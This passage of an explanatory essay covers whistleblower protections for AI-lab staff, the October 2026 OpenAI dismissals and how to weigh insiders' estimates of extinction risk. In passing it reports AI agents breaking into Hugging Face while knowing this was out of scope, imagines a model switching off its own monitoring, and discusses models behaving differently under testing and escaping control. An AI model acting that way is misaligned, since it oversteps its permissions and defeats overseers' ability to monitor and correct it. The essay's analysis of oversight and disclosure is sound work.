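A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on its subject, who receives it and the employee's grounds for it.

| Law or bill | What the report must be about | Who may receive it | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules for AI developers | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Reasonable cause to believe |
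| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, a public authority or, under conditions, the public | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A breach of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act | Reasonable belief |

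Suppose a pretraining researcher at a lab in San Francisco posts on X that most of her colleagues privately fear extinction, and the lab fires her for it.

SB 53 wouldn't help her, because the public isn't on its list of recipients for protected disclosures. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the act doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. She might not qualify anyway, because only a "covered employee" can use the protection for reports of catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks the definition could cover a large part of a lab's staff or only some of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Hubinger would almost certainly be covered, but a pretraining researcher might not be.

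California's attorney general would be a right recipient for the same sentence, but its content would probably still fall short. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Extinction is far above that threshold, and the act lists escape from the developer's control as one of the causes. But her colleagues' fear of some future system is hardly a *specific* danger. A report that a particular model had switched off its own monitoring last Tuesday would be much stronger.

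She would do better to report the softened language. SB 53 forbids the biggest developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Any employee, covered or not, can report a suspected breach to the authorities under California's general whistleblower law. If her company had announced that the risk of losing control of its models was negligible, and she had heard the executives who approved the announcement say the opposite, the law would protect her for telling the attorney general what they had said. California therefore protects a claim like Coxon's about executives better than his claim about colleagues in general, provided the employee takes it to the right office.

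The law also makes retaliation easier to prove. According to FindLaw, an employee who sues has to show only that her protected report contributed to the decision to punish her. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The state's own penalty is weak. LawAI puts the maximum at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue collects in under eleven minutes.

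The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, is more generous because it sometimes protects people who go public. It has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If the researcher worked in Dublin under an Irish contract, her post still wouldn't be protected, because saying "my colleagues are frightened" doesn't allege a breach of any law. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, give the example of a powerful model with inadequate cybersecurity, which would breach Article 55 of the AI Act. Article 55 also requires developers of such models to assess and reduce serious risks, so she could report that her employer had skipped an assessment and mention her colleagues' fears as part of the evidence.

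Article 15 of the Directive would let her tell the public about the skipped assessment if she had already reported it to an authority and nobody had taken appropriate action in time, normally within three months. She could go public at once if she had reasonable grounds to think the breach might pose an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Extinction would be irreversible, but a judge might doubt that something predicted "by the end of the decade" is imminent.

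Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. This gap matters here because an AI that builds its own successors would probably do so inside a lab before any customer saw it. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, says people outside Europe can use the European Commission's channel for reports about the AI Act, but the Directive protects only those whose contracts fall under EU law. The researcher in San Francisco could therefore send in a report and still lose her job.

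European human rights law may protect more disclosures than the Directive does. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights sided with Raphaël Halet, who had leaked clients' tax documents from the accounting firm PwC to a journalist, even though the tax arrangements in them were legal. The court accepted that disclosing information can deserve protection because the information contributes to an important public debate. An employee in Dublin who was fired for describing what colleagues believe could at least try that argument.

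The US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. It would also cover former employees and contractors, and give people who win their cases double back pay. But it wouldn't protect a post on X. In a paper also titled *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to add protection for going public as a last resort, which they call unprecedented in the US. That is broadly true for private companies, but government employees sometimes have such protection already. In 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to take marshals off overnight flights.

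The researcher could write to a senator instead. She would have to show that she reasonably believed her lab had failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete those words because the wording forces an employee to argue both that the danger exists and that the company's response is inadequate, and lets the company cite almost any response in its defence. At Anthropic, the employee and the company could both quote Hubinger, who wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence but is trying its best.

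*The Future of AI Regulation* (Smulison) reports that the bill is pending in both chambers of Congress. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that two senators offered nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave it its best chance of a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a separate Senate draft would override state AI laws. That might weaken existing protection, depending on whether the final wording preserved SB 53's whistleblower rules.

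New York's labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. They can report it to a public body, including an elected local council, but they normally have to try telling a manager first. If a researcher employed in New York repeated her post to the City Council, she would be reporting to an eligible body, but she would still need to report a danger more specific than her colleagues' fear.

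The Council is also considering a pilot scheme to reward AI whistleblowers, which WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* calls the first of its kind in the country. Existing schemes often pay a share of any resulting penalty. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. The researcher would get nothing under such a scheme, since no agency can fine a lab just because its staff are afraid. New York could instead pay a flat sum for useful information, but paying for accounts of private conversations would be unwise, because they are easy to invent and a reward would encourage people to do so.

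Coxon had resigned, so he no longer had a job to lose. His main legal risk would have been a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and a company would struggle to convince a judge that what a colleague said about fearing death qualifies as a trade secret.

### Protection is not proof

None of these laws requires the employee to be right. Article 6 of the Directive protects her if she had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when she reported it. Koivula and Koch stress that protection doesn't depend on whether an investigation later confirms a breach. This is sensible, because an employee usually sees only part of what is going on, and few would report anything if they could lose their jobs over an honest mistake.

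A court can therefore rule in a whistleblower's favour without finding that the report was true. In the imaginary lab with ten worried but well-connected researchers, any of the other 90 could reasonably but wrongly believe that most of the lab was frightened. If one of them reported this to the right authority as part of a qualifying complaint, the law could rightly protect that researcher even though the statement about colleagues was false.

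Sincerity may not be enough for legal protection, however. LawAI notes that under SB 53 an employee needs only good faith to use a company's anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to sue over retaliation. Someone who sincerely repeated a rumour from a party might meet the first standard but not the second. An accurate post on X would also go unprotected because of where its author published it, so a lack of protection doesn't show that a report is false.

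### Why employees stay silent

Few people at the labs complained before Coxon, which sceptics may take as evidence that few are frightened. The strength of that evidence depends on how freely staff could speak.

OpenAI's old exit agreements, which Kokotajlo refused to sign, barred former employees from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreements existed. If researchers left and said nothing bad about OpenAI, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had promised not to. The agreements still allowed praise, so what the public heard from former staff was bound to be too favourable.

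Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged in July 2024 that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

Legal threats can make silence much weaker evidence that few staff are worried, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose either 200 people at a lab or only five have a serious worry, and each worried person has a one-in-50 chance of saying so publicly in a given year. The chance that nobody speaks that year is about 2% if 200 are worried and about 90% if five are. Silence is then about 51 times as probable if only five are worried, which makes it strong evidence for the smaller number. If legal threats cut each person's chance of speaking to one in 1,000, the chance of silence rises to 82% with 200 worried people and over 99% with five. Silence is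 then only 1.2 times as probable if five are worried, so it is almost no evidence for the smaller number.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. All four of the current OpenAI employees among them withheld their names. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them, because those laws cover illegal conduct and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

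1. Never use agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, or take away vested pay because of such criticism.
2. Give current and former staff an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff speak publicly about risks as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

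Labs have adopted some protections for staff who speak out. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers. Anthropic promised in its responsible scaling policy of October 2024 that no such clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or from disclosing the clause itself. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't require them to involve an independent organisation, though, and LawAI thinks companies could probably work out who had sent a report. Open criticism has become fairly common at Anthropic, judging by Hubinger and Marks. No frontier lab appears to have promised to tolerate staff publishing confidential information as a last resort.

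Even without an exit agreement, staff have a lot to lose. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, around half of it in equity, and say courts haven't settled whether someone who wins a retaliation case can recover unvested shares. They add that many researchers at frontier labs hold visas that depend on their employer, so losing a job could also mean leaving the country.

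### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say exactly what the three had done.

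Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep advanced AI monitorable. The researchers' open letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

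Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a real rule and enforce it more strictly against people who cause trouble. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages to METR and the investigation's findings, and know how OpenAI had treated others who broke the same rules. Even if the researchers' account is accurate and California law governs their contracts, SB 53 might not protect them, because an outside evaluator like METR isn't among the recipients it lists. They would have a better case if they had also raised a qualifying concern with a manager and could show that this contributed to the decision.

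*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the three researchers warned the firings may have a "chilling" effect on colleagues. That could happen even if OpenAI is telling the truth, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell what is safe to say. Cautious ones will probably avoid more than the rules forbid. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty over a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

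Neither side says that OpenAI fired anyone for describing colleagues' fears. But an OpenAI employee thinking of backing Coxon had more reason to hesitate in November than in September, so employees' silence since the dismissals is weaker evidence that they aren't worried.

### When going public is right

Whether the law protects a disclosure does not determine whether making it is ethical. In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok described whistleblowing as a combination of dissent, breach of loyalty and accusation, and drew duties from each. A dissenter should get the facts right and consider whether the public will benefit. Loyalty requires trying to fix the problem inside the organisation first, unless there is no time or no hope of success. An accuser should be fair to the accused, and should preferably speak openly so that others can judge the accuser's motives.

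Coxon spoke under his own name, but he was less fair to the executives he accused of softening their language. He didn't name them, so suspicion fell on all of them, including any who had been frank. Nor could any of them answer the charge, because he hadn't identified the remarks he meant.

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed a stricter test in the early 1980s. He thought an employee may go public if the company threatens serious harm and the employee has told a superior, then tried every route inside the company, up to the board. Going public becomes a duty only if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that disclosure will prevent the harm.

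Coxon alleged catastrophic harm. The requirement to go to the board fits his case badly because it is meant for cases where leaders don't know about the danger, and he said that many executives already feared it. He had no documents to prove what colleagues believed, and since earlier resignations had changed little, he had little reason to be confident that his would change more. Under De George's test, he may have been free to speak, but he had no duty to. The senators' bill doesn't change this, because the test depends on what he had reason to expect beforehand.

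Michael Davis objected to this approach in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996). He argued that whistleblowers usually suffer heavily and seldom prevent the harm, so a theory built on preventing harm explains very little of what we admire in them. He used the case of Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers who had opposed launching *Challenger* in the cold. Boisjoly told the presidential commission what had happened the night before the launch. His testimony came too late to save the crew, yet people regard him as a model whistleblower.

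Davis thought the duty to speak comes from complicity, so employees have this duty if their work would otherwise contribute to serious wrongdoing by their organisation and their belief that it would is justified and true. On this view, a pretraining researcher, who makes models more capable, has a stronger duty than someone who runs the office network. Resigning ends her future contribution, but her past work remains in the company's models. Because Davis requires the belief to be true, we can't be certain whether Coxon had a duty to speak until we know whether the labs are behaving wrongly. A judge can't wait for that, which is another reason for the law to require only a reasonable belief.

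### Repeating what colleagues said in confidence

All three philosophers were writing about organisations that do something wrong. A researcher who tells a friend over lunch that she is scared has done nothing wrong, and may have spoken only because she trusted the friend. If the friend repeats it and names her, she could face reporters, online abuse or an angry manager. Other colleagues may then stop confiding in anyone, and staff will know even less about each other's views.

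An executive who tells the public that the danger is small but tells colleagues that it is enormous has a much weaker claim to secrecy. People may rely on the public statement when they vote on AI policy or buy shares. There is a good case for exposing the contradiction, though the employee could give the executive's name to a regulator rather than post it online.

Naming colleagues gives outsiders the most to check, because reporters can ask each person whether the account is true. But a denial would be weak evidence, since someone who hides a fear from the press will probably also deny having expressed it. Reporting only totals avoids most of the harm of naming people. "Of the 32 colleagues I discussed this with, 18 said they were frightened" identifies nobody and is far more informative than "the people building AI". Small groups need more care, because saying that two of a lab's four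 heads of pretraining are terrified puts all four under suspicion.

An aggregate figure still depends on the reporter's honesty and memory. Coxon could have let a journalist or legislator check it by giving them the names in confidence, if his colleagues agreed. Chen reports that Menin has invited employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Coxon could also have asked each of the 32 whether he could count them, and published how many agreed, how many refused and how many said they weren't worried. Even a large number of refusals would have been informative.

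Colleagues can also state their views publicly themselves, as Hubinger and Marks did. This breaks no confidence and lets each person choose their own words and qualifications. Coxon didn't need to repeat anything Hubinger might have told him in private, because Hubinger gave his own estimate publicly the next day. But people who volunteer their views aren't representative, and a campaign for everyone to declare their p(doom) would put pressure on those who would rather not.

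A private deposit could reduce the risk of going first. Koivula and Koch describe a service called Psst, where employees can store encrypted information and ask for contact only if others raise similar concerns. Lab staff could deposit their beliefs in the same way. Each would sign a statement such as "I put the chance of human extinction by the end of 2036 at 10% or more", on condition that nobody opens it until 100 people at the same company have deposited one. If only 40 did, they would all remain anonymous. If 100 did, nobody would have to speak alone, and the public would learn that at least 100 staff held this view, though not what share of the whole company did.

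### Openness and restraint

The case for lab staff stating their own views openly is strong. Governments are deciding whether to slow AI development, and they should know if the people doing the work think it has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. Employees can share their own estimates without breaking a confidence or revealing how a model works. Open statements can also make staff less likely to misjudge what their colleagues privately think.

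One argument for restraint is that listeners may take an estimate from someone at Anthropic as a finding from inside the lab, when it may be a guess the employee picked up from a book or a colleague. Qualifications also get lost in retelling, as Hubinger's did. An employee who argues in public may also lose the trust of managers who would have listened in private, and so lose some chance of making the next model safer.

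These are better reasons for stating a view carefully than for keeping it secret. A researcher can give her probability of a specific outcome by a specific date, say whether it rests on test results, general arguments or instinct, and add that she speaks only for herself. The arguments for restraint are much stronger against telling the public what other people think, because those people can't add their own qualifications and may not have agreed to the disclosure. If she wants the public to know how many colleagues share her fear, she could press the lab to let an independent survey centre ask them.

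## What a sincere belief shows about the danger itself

Suppose a survey centre asked Anthropic's research staff, and 70% of them put the chance of human extinction within ten years at 10% or more. That would settle the claim about what staff believe for one lab. A reader who had put the risk at one in a thousand would still have to decide whether to raise that estimate to one in ten, keep it or choose something in between.

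If the staff's belief came from things only insiders can see, outsiders should shift their own views a long way towards it. If it came from arguments in books and blog posts, outsiders can read those themselves, and learning that many employees find them convincing adds less.

### What insiders can see

Axios points out that frontier labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future ones months ahead. Staff may therefore be reacting to progress that nobody outside knows about. They also tend to hear first when a model misbehaves, though not always promptly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, notes that OpenAI's agents misbehaved for months before the company understood what was happening, and that it didn't know about some of their hacks for weeks.

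Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing. But he concedes that many lab researchers bet on AI very early and have forecast its abilities better than he could have. That record is a good reason to listen to them about what AI will soon be able to do.

For the danger claim to be true, people would have to build capable AI and lose control of it, and the loss of control would have to kill everyone. Suppose an outsider gives these three steps probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to a 1% risk. If the outsider then defers to insiders on the first step and raises it to 90%, the risk rises only to 1.8%. To reach 10%, the outsider would also have to raise each of the other two steps to about a third.

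Lab staff know something about the second step, because they see how models behave in tests and how well the monitoring works. They have no obvious advantage in judging the third step, which depends on weapons, how governments respond, and how hard it would be to reach people in remote places.

Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority could be another reason to believe the staff. If people become more worried as they gain access to internal results, something in those results is probably worrying. But senior people at Anthropic may have joined earlier, when the company was small and mainly attracted people who were already afraid. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by asking staff what they thought before they joined and what had changed their minds.

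Christiano's warning counts for more because he seems to have changed his mind. Chivers says he had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. His concern about AI isn't new, though, as he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016.

### Why a thousand worried employees are not a thousand opinions

If people who fear AI seek out a lab known for safety, most of its staff will be afraid even if nothing inside the lab is frightening. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that something similar happens across the field. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce that belief. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that stating a high p(doom) has become a way for safety researchers to show commitment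 to the cause.

Lambert says people at OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their view of technical progress, and that his friends outside the two companies think so too. This is an outsider's impression, and Lambert also has a stake, since he supports openly released models and expects governments to restrict them severely if somebody uses one for a serious attack. But he doesn't doubt that the fear is real. He says a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority.

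Staff who have read the same essays and argued over the same lunches will also tend to make the same mistakes. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out in 1985 how much this matters. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they asked how many independent experts would leave a decision-maker with the same uncertainty as a given number of experts whose opinions are correlated. For experts who are equally reliable, the answer is

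effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If each estimate has an error variance of σ², the average of *m* independent estimates has a variance of σ²/*m*, and the average of *n* correlated estimates has a variance of σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula for the effective number.

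| People who share the view | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

However many people a lab employs, their opinions count as at most 1/ρ independent opinions, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, the first three researchers count as nearly two independent opinions, and the next 997 add about one and a half. Two equally well-informed outsiders would add more than those 997 if their errors were unrelated to the lab's and to each other's.

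This greatly affects what a reader should conclude. Suppose the reader initially puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and each independent opinion that the danger is serious has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Twenty independent opinions would raise the reader's estimate to 97%. A thousand opinions with a ρ of 0.3 have roughly the weight of 3.3 independent ones, and would raise it to just under 4%. That is nearly four times the starting estimate and enough to worry about, but far lower than the fears of a thousand experts might seem to justify.

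Nobody knows the real ρ for a lab, because measuring it would require comparing people's estimates with the true risk, which is in dispute. It may also differ from question to question. Researchers who work on different parts of a model could judge its abilities fairly independently and still rely on the same argument about extinction.

### What a 10% risk of something unprecedented means

Axios remarks that almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Engineers can test aircraft parts until they break, and can measure the risk of flying as a frequency by counting flights and crashes, but there is nothing to count for extinction caused by AI.

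Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk of an AI catastrophe with the risk of a large asteroid impact, which nobody has observed either. Astronomers can extrapolate from the thousands of small impacts they have seen, because physics relates an asteroid's size to how often one that big arrives and how much damage it does. AI has no record of similar events and no equivalent theory, so estimates of its risk rest on personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

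Researchers who give the same number can also hold different beliefs. One might put the risk at 10% because she thinks there is an 80% chance that alignment is manageable and the risk is practically zero, and a 20% chance that it isn't and the risk is 50%. Another might think that every way of building superintelligence carries about a 10% risk, however much anyone learns beforehand. The first researcher should expect her estimate to move towards zero or 50% as evidence comes in, so she has a strong reason to want more time for research. The second would gain much less from waiting.

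People's answers may also depend on the units. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave examples of very rare events. Experts who have thought about the subject presumably give more consistent answers, but nobody seems to have checked how much more consistent.

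Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, testified under oath on 2 December 2025 as an expert witness for Musk in the lawsuit against OpenAI. In the deposition, a lawyer asked him whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk". Russell called this "the right question", according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He said he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates came from, and he supposed that the 25% mentioned by the economist Daron Acemoglu was simply a best guess. When the lawyer asked again, Russell said such an estimate was very difficult to make, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

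Russell nevertheless used the guesses in his argument. He thought people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids, and he said that no statement by the experts or chief executives suggested AI was anywhere near that safe. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's limit. Even if Hubinger's figure were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be a thousand times that limit.

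The Decoder reports that OpenAI tried to keep Russell's testimony out of the trial, calling it "dystopian", although Altman and Russell had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction. A better objection is that nobody can prove that the annual risk from *any* radically new technology is below 1 in 100 million. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that when a government restricts what people may do, it owes the public an explanation, and that it can't give one if the forecaster has only a hunch.

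Russell, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the percentages are guesses. Russell wants developers to show that their systems are safe enough before making them more capable, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to justify costly restrictions. A survey showing that every Anthropic employee believes there is a 10% risk of catastrophe wouldn't establish which position is right.

### Four months of argument in 2022

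The most thorough attempt to compare estimates of extinction risk was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 experts on AI and other threats and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. They wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and could win money for persuading others.

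The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The AI experts disagreed just as much among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of debate. They suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when no result can prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were about the long run. Coxon could have made the same mistake about his colleagues.

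The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* adds that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. This is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone whose views are near the middle of a group may find it easier to guess what the group thinks. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

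A smaller follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from broader differences in how they saw the world.

By September 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%.

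On each of the four measures, the experts had given the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But the same rapid improvement in large models contributed to all of them, so the real ratio is probably not much higher than the ratio for a single result.

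Those results concern the first step of the danger claim, that AI will soon be very capable. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, to about 1%. Events since 2022 have made that assumption much easier to accept, so their estimate of 0.38% now looks too low by their own reasoning. That doesn't mean the experts' 3% was right. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than those who did badly.

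### Critics who accept that the fear is real

Marcus doesn't dispute Coxon's account of what people at the labs think, but says some of Coxon's other claims are speculative and outside his expertise. Marcus takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, but knows of no realistic way for AI to kill everyone. He calls talk of imminent extinction an absurd fantasy that distracts from harms AI is already causing.

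The usual reply is that a beginner can confidently expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the winning moves. The comparison works if AI becomes far more capable than people and ends up working against them, but it gives no reason to expect either. Some participants in the tournament argued, more practically, that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI that had already taken over would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Marcus's objection is therefore strongest against the literal claim that AI could "kill us all", and weaker against Christiano's warning that people could permanently lose control and that most of them could die.

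Lambert objects to the idea that AI will improve itself explosively. He expects AI to speed up research, but thinks human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities will limit the gains. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before fits both his view and Hubinger's. Hubinger's view will become more likely if the speed-up keeps growing with each new model, and Lambert's will if it levels off.

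Newport, a computer scientist, thinks the frightened employees are really talking about one kind of agent, which has hacking tools, a language model without its usual guardrails, few limits on what it may do, and days to work without supervision. He has compared giving such agents powerful tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. He doesn't believe they can become superintelligent, but he thinks they will cause serious harm and that the labs should stop building them. He attributes the labs' interest in them to a quasi-religious belief that superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

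If Newport is right about the source of the danger, his solution is far easier than stopping all AI progress. But his claim that the labs could drop these agents with almost no effect on their projected revenue is hard to believe. A customer who wants a week's programming done wants an agent that can work unattended, and so does a lab that hopes to automate its own research. The labs' restraint also wouldn't be enough by itself. A reader replying to Lambert predicted that if anyone openly released a model as capable as OpenAI's best, people would immediately run it with almost no safeguards.

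Emil Michael of the Pentagon said Coxon's thread combined "fear of data centers, fear of change" and everything else people were anxious about, according to TNW's *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (2026). Such fears may explain why so many people shared the thread. They are a poor explanation of why Hubinger, whose job depends on data centres, puts the risk above 10%, and even if they did explain it, that wouldn't show he is wrong.

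The Next Web reports that Michael also argued that the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with government could deal with any harms. Markets do punish some failures. For example, a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems will lose customers and face lawsuits. But these penalties come after the damage, and companies can learn from them only if they survive, so they are little help in preventing a mistake that would kill everyone.

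### Evidence that outsiders could judge

Coxon gave the public very little information that could settle any of these disputes. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he named no project that someone could shut down and gave no example of leaders ignoring a warning sign. She thinks his vagueness might encourage other researchers to speak, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything, but that more detail might already have led to some change.

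Insiders would help most by describing incidents, because outsiders can interpret these without trusting anyone's feelings. The security experts Hall interviewed in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* think the incidents already on record call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Lambert takes some comfort from the fact that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to do their assigned task. One of his readers replied with a finding by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that the agents "knew hacking Hugging Face was out of scope" and very rarely stopped because of it. Lambert and the reader draw different conclusions from the same published behaviour, which anyone else can also interpret.

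We also can't tell how common incidents are from a list of them unless we know how many cases were checked. Newport cites an OpenAI scan of "tens of millions" of records of coding agents at work that found no high-severity incidents. If there were 30 million records, and the scan would have caught every such incident, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 10 million. That is reassuring about ordinary coding agents, but it is weak evidence about the long, unsupervised runs that worry Newport. Labs should publish the same figures for those runs, along with how many hours the agents ran and how long staff took to notice each problem.

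Evaluation results would be more informative if labs published how their tests failed as well as the scores. An outsider would want to know how often a test missed bad behaviour that researchers had planted, and whether the model behaved differently when it could distinguish the test from real use. Where details could help an attacker or a competitor, an outside evaluator could check them and publish the rates.

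Safety plans matter most for the future systems that Hubinger fears, because those systems haven't produced any incidents or test results yet. Anthropic must have at least partial plans for aligning superintelligence, and independent researchers could look for flaws in them. Before it trains its next model, the company could also announce which results would make it stop and who has the authority to decide. Outsiders could then compare the results with what the company did.
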